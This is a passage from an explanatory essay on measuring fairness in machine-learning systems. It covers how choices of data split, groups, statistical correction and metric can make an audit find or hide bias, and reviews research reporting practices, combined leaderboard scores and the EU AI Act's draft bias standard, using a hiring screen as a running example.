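| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On average, logistic regression was about twice as unfair as the other three by this metric, but on one division of the data it looked like the fairest. An honest developer who divided the data only once could have drawn that division by chance and been misled.

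A developer can also keep the data fixed and choose the groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated an algorithm that made random errors on 100 people, and sorted those people into two groups in 1,000 random ways. The algorithm was unbiased by design, but in a simulation like this about 50 of the 1,000 sortings will show a gap in error rates of 17 percentage points or more. Someone can therefore report a sorting with a large gap or one with a gap near zero, depending on whether they want to find discrimination or deny it.

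The usual remedy is to widen the intervals according to the number of comparisons, but this can be abused as well. On data from an American health survey, Meding and Hagendorff found a 12.1-point gap in true positive rates by race. The ordinary interval ran from 0.3 to 23.8 points, so the gap was just significant. Corrected for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 points, and the gap was no longer significant. Correcting for just one attribute besides race would also have made it non-significant. The correction is right for somebody who searched all 134 attributes for a gap, but not for somebody who meant to test race from the start. A vendor could add irrelevant attributes to an audit to make a real gap look like noise.

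Choosing the metric after seeing the results is harder to guard against, because no statistical correction applies when the metrics really disagree. On the same data, 8 of 12 metrics indicated a bias against Black people and 4 indicated a bias against white people. Some of those differences were probably too small to matter, but someone arguing for either conclusion could have picked a metric to support it.

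A model's score can vary even when the metric stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) predicted which Americans had public health insurance and found that the same model's fairness score, measured by equalized odds, varied widely with how they evaluated it. For the hiring screen, the evaluation choices might include which of three cutoffs to use, whether to drop incomplete applications and whether to merge small ethnic groups. These alone give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible scores. Simson and colleagues recommend calculating the score for every plausible combination and showing the whole spread, a method they call multiverse analysis. Readers could then see if the vendor's brochure gave the only one of the 12 scores without a large gap.

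The simplest protection is a dated plan, written before the test, that lists the groups, the metric, the tolerance, the cutoff and the rules for leaving people out. Afterwards, the company reports every analysis it ran. Black and colleagues, and Meding and Hagendorff, recommend registering such plans in advance, as many psychologists and medical researchers now do. A plan doesn't fix a bad metric, and a company can still run private trials before writing one. But if a buyer asks for the plan and the company doesn't provide one, the buyer has reason to trust the score less.

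### What research papers report

Many methods for making systems fairer or more robust come from research papers, so vendors tend to pick up researchers' habits. Roth and colleagues sorted the 74 papers in their survey by whether the reported results could have revealed specification overfitting, meaning an improvement on one metric that makes something else worse.

| Level of analysis | What the paper reports | Papers |
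|---|---|---|
| None | At most one specification metric and one task metric | 26 |
| Cross-specification | Two or more specification metrics | 42 |
| Task performance | Correctness in detail, for example by subgroup or on several test sets | 4 |
| Comprehensive | Both of the above | 2 |

A paper that gives one fairness gap and one accuracy figure is at the lowest level, because overall accuracy can stay the same while a system gets slightly better on common cases and much worse on rare ones. The accuracy figure would still expose a program that rejects everyone.

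The count of 26 makes the field look a little worse than it is, because ten of those papers only measured a property and didn't try to improve it. Of the 62 that did try, 16 had no such analysis. But the second level is easy to reach. A paper that tests an image classifier against two similar attacks qualifies, even if it contains nothing about fairness or rare classes.

Only 30 of the 74 papers stated the scope or limits of their metric or method, and only 15 discussed how developers should or should not use it. Roth and colleagues chose the most cited papers from major conferences and journals between 2018 and mid-2023, so the figures describe influential work from that period, not the whole field today. An earlier study, *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), found similar gaps in a different sample of 200 papers on language and vision.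 Most gave no error bars, few broke results down by group, and none analysed fairness. Phrases like "significantly better" were common, but most papers had not calculated whether the differences were significant.

Roth and colleagues suggest holding back some metrics, as developers hold back test data. Luz de Araujo turned this into a standard procedure in his dissertation by improving a model on some specifications and judging it on others. Similarly, if the hiring company adjusts its screen until the true positive rates for men and women match, an auditor could check precision, or the rates for older applicants, without telling the company beforehand.

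In 2022, Pfohl and several co-authors published the only paper in the survey with a concrete recommendation. They predicted patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, and imagined a clinic that prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol, to everyone above a certain risk. They estimated the net benefit to all patients and to subgroups defined by sex, race and illnesses such as diabetes. They trained some models with a fairness penalty, and trained others normally and adjusted the cutoffs afterwards.

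Pfohl and his co-authors advise against the penalties, which "typically do not improve model performance or confer greater net benefit". A developer should instead pick the model whose predicted risks are most accurate within each group, then set each group's cutoff to match its real risk. For example, if the clinic treats patients whose risk is at least 10%, and a score of 8% in one group corresponds to a real risk of 10%, the cutoff for that group should be 8%. They add that developers should report openly, involve the people affected and think through how the decisions will affect patients.

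This advice is unusually clear, but it comes from one medical decision in which the clinic could treat everyone who would benefit. An American employer couldn't simply copy it, because federal law forbids setting different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex.

### Many scores and one grade

One response to the weakness of a single metric is to publish many. Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) popularized this approach in 2022. It tested 30 models on 16 main types of task and, where possible, measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency for each. A reader could see, for example, that a model was accurate but changed its answers after a typing error. Stanford has since split the project into separate leaderboards. The safety leaderboard includes BBQ, a bias test. The capabilities leaderboard, launched in 2025, ranks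 models by their average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, none of which measures fairness.

A report with many metrics is useful as long as it presents them separately. Averaging them into the single grade that buyers like can produce absurd results. The next table scores each gap as 100 minus its size in points, so that higher is better in every row.

| | Original hiring screen | Reject everyone |
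|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85 | 65 |
| Equal selection rates | 76 | 100 |
| Equal true positive rates | 80 | 100 |
| Equal false positive rates | 98 | 100 |
| Average | 84.75 | 91.25 |

The program that rejects everyone beats the original screen by 6.5 points, and adding another metric on which the original screen has a gap of more than 6.5 points would increase that lead. Giving accuracy more weight would reverse the result, but then the result depends on the choice of weights, which somebody has to justify.

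*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found both the objection that single scores hide distinct qualities and the objection that leaderboards combine criteria that don't belong together. It also found that many of the 22 concerns it identified are missing from the checklists that research institutions use, so peer review may miss them.

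A buyer who needs a ranking is safer setting a minimum for each measure, discarding the systems that miss any of them, and comparing the rest on the measure that matters most for the job. A minimum accuracy of 80% would exclude the program that rejects everyone, despite its perfect fairness scores.

### What a pass means under the EU AI Act

A good score can serve as marketing, and in the European Union it may soon have legal consequences too. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, which must meet requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and other matters. Those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools, as part of a package called the AI Omnibus, which has since amended the Act.

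The Act's presumption in favour of systems that follow a harmonised standard begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the parts of a requirement that the standard covers.

The first such standard for the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so following it does not show how a hiring program treats women.

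The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The bias draft opened for public comment only in October 2026, so it will probably miss that deadline. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under that wording, companies have a large part in deciding what counts as bias.

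The draft does address several of the problems described above. Napolitano reports that it acknowledges that no system can do well on every bias metric at once. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age and disability, both left out of New York's hiring law. They must choose and justify a metric for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. They must also show that the system is acceptable, so a small, inconclusive test should not be enough. The results go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. Testing the data and the system's output is mandatory, but testing its real-world effects is only recommended.

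Roth and colleagues find two assumptions in the Act, the first being that some metric can accurately measure each requirement. The draft partly addresses this by making providers justify their metric, which is better than prescribing one for every purpose. But a persuasive justification can still be wrong, as with the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need.

Their second assumption is that adapting a system until it passes won't make it worse in other ways. The Act gives no guidance on how to improve a system that fails, which matters because the hate speech detector got worse on ordinary tweets after training on HateCheck. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, so a system whose performance collapsed entirely should fail those requirements. But a system could easily still pass if the loss were smaller or confined to a minority of users.

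Roth and colleagues were also concerned that suing compliant providers would become much harder. Their argument relied partly on a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue providers that broke the rules. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, so this part of their argument no longer applies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for products sold after December 9, 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone. Rejected applicants will mostly need evidence to bring claims under ordinary discrimination law instead.

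Outsiders may have trouble getting evidence of a system's bias. Napolitano points out that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Bias in Facebook's job advertising came to light because a campaign group, Global Witness, ran its own test. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw the group's advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw its advertisements for mechanics. The French equalities regulator found in October 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta had argued that its system simply looks for the people most likely to be interested, and it rejected the ruling. An internal audit that measured only how many people clicked might well have supported Meta's argument.

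The development of the standards is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request on November 27 for the Commission to make the process more open. *Standardised bias?* says the Commission wants the standards to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but questions whether the field has reached that point on bias and whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle the matter.

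### Should the law fix the threshold?

The draft lets each provider set its own tolerance. A regulator could prescribe one instead, as the American four-fifths rule does for the ratio between selection rates. Companies would then know in advance what they have to achieve, and small ones wouldn't need to hire a statistician to defend a tolerance they chose. Buyers could compare vendors, and an inspector with limited time could check a number much faster than a 40-page justification. Most importantly, a company couldn't choose a generous tolerance to suit its product. The original hiring screen, with its 20-point gap, would have passed under a 25-point tolerance that was fixed before the test and explained at length.

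A fixed threshold gives companies a target that they can meet by withdrawing offers from one group or by hiring almost nobody. The right threshold also depends on the decision. A gap of 5 points in who sees an advertisement is less serious than the same gap in whose cancer a program detects. And a threshold means little for an employer with only 30 applicants from a group, because rates measured on so few people vary widely by chance.

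A sensible compromise would be for a regulator to set a threshold and treat a failure as a reason to investigate, but not let a pass alone protect a company. The four-fifths rule already works roughly this way, since a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer didn't discriminate. The EU's presumption of conformity goes further and gives companies a legal advantage for passing. That would be easier to defend if a pass also required a minimum accuracy for each group and enough people in the test to make the result informative.

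### Two claims about the hiring screen

The company now wants to advertise its improved screen. Its marketing department suggests:

> Our screening program is fair and free of bias.

No evidence could show that the program is fair in every respect. It would have to satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, which is impossible when the groups' base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect. It would also have to do so for every group and combination of groups, in every job and city, as measured against an unprejudiced record of who was qualified, whereas the company ran only one test, on two groups.

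A claim that the evidence could support is longer:

> We tested version 2 of our screen on 2,000 applicants for one job in one city in May. It selected 80% of the applicants whom recruiters had judged qualified in each of two groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The true difference between the groups' rates could be up to about 7 points either way, which is within the 10-point limit we set beforehand. The screen classified 86% of all applicants correctly, compared with 85% for version 1. It selected 20% of unqualified applicants in group A and 5% in group B. We have not tested it for age or disability, or for other jobs.

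Each part needs its own evidence, and a buyer can ask for it piece by piece.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Version 2, one job, one city, May | A record of the exact version, settings and cutoff, and of how the company chose the applicants |
| 80% in each group | The counts for both groups, including the people the screen rejected |
| Judged qualified by recruiters | A second review of a sample of applicants by people who don't know the first verdict or the applicant's group |
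| Within a limit set beforehand | A dated plan, and a list of every analysis the company ran |
| 86% compared with 85% | Both versions' decisions on the same applicants, with accuracy for each group |
| 20% and 5% of the unqualified | The counts of unqualified applicants, and a reason for putting equal true positive rates first |

The accuracy figures support "about as accurate as before" but not "more accurate", because the difference is only 20 people out of 2,000 and could be chance. The company should also keep the sentence about unqualified applicants, even though it is the least flattering, because without it a reader might assume that the screen treats the two groups alike in every respect.

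Few advertisements have room for the full claim. A shorter version that links to it would still be accurate: "In a test in May, our screen selected qualified applicants from two groups at similar rates."
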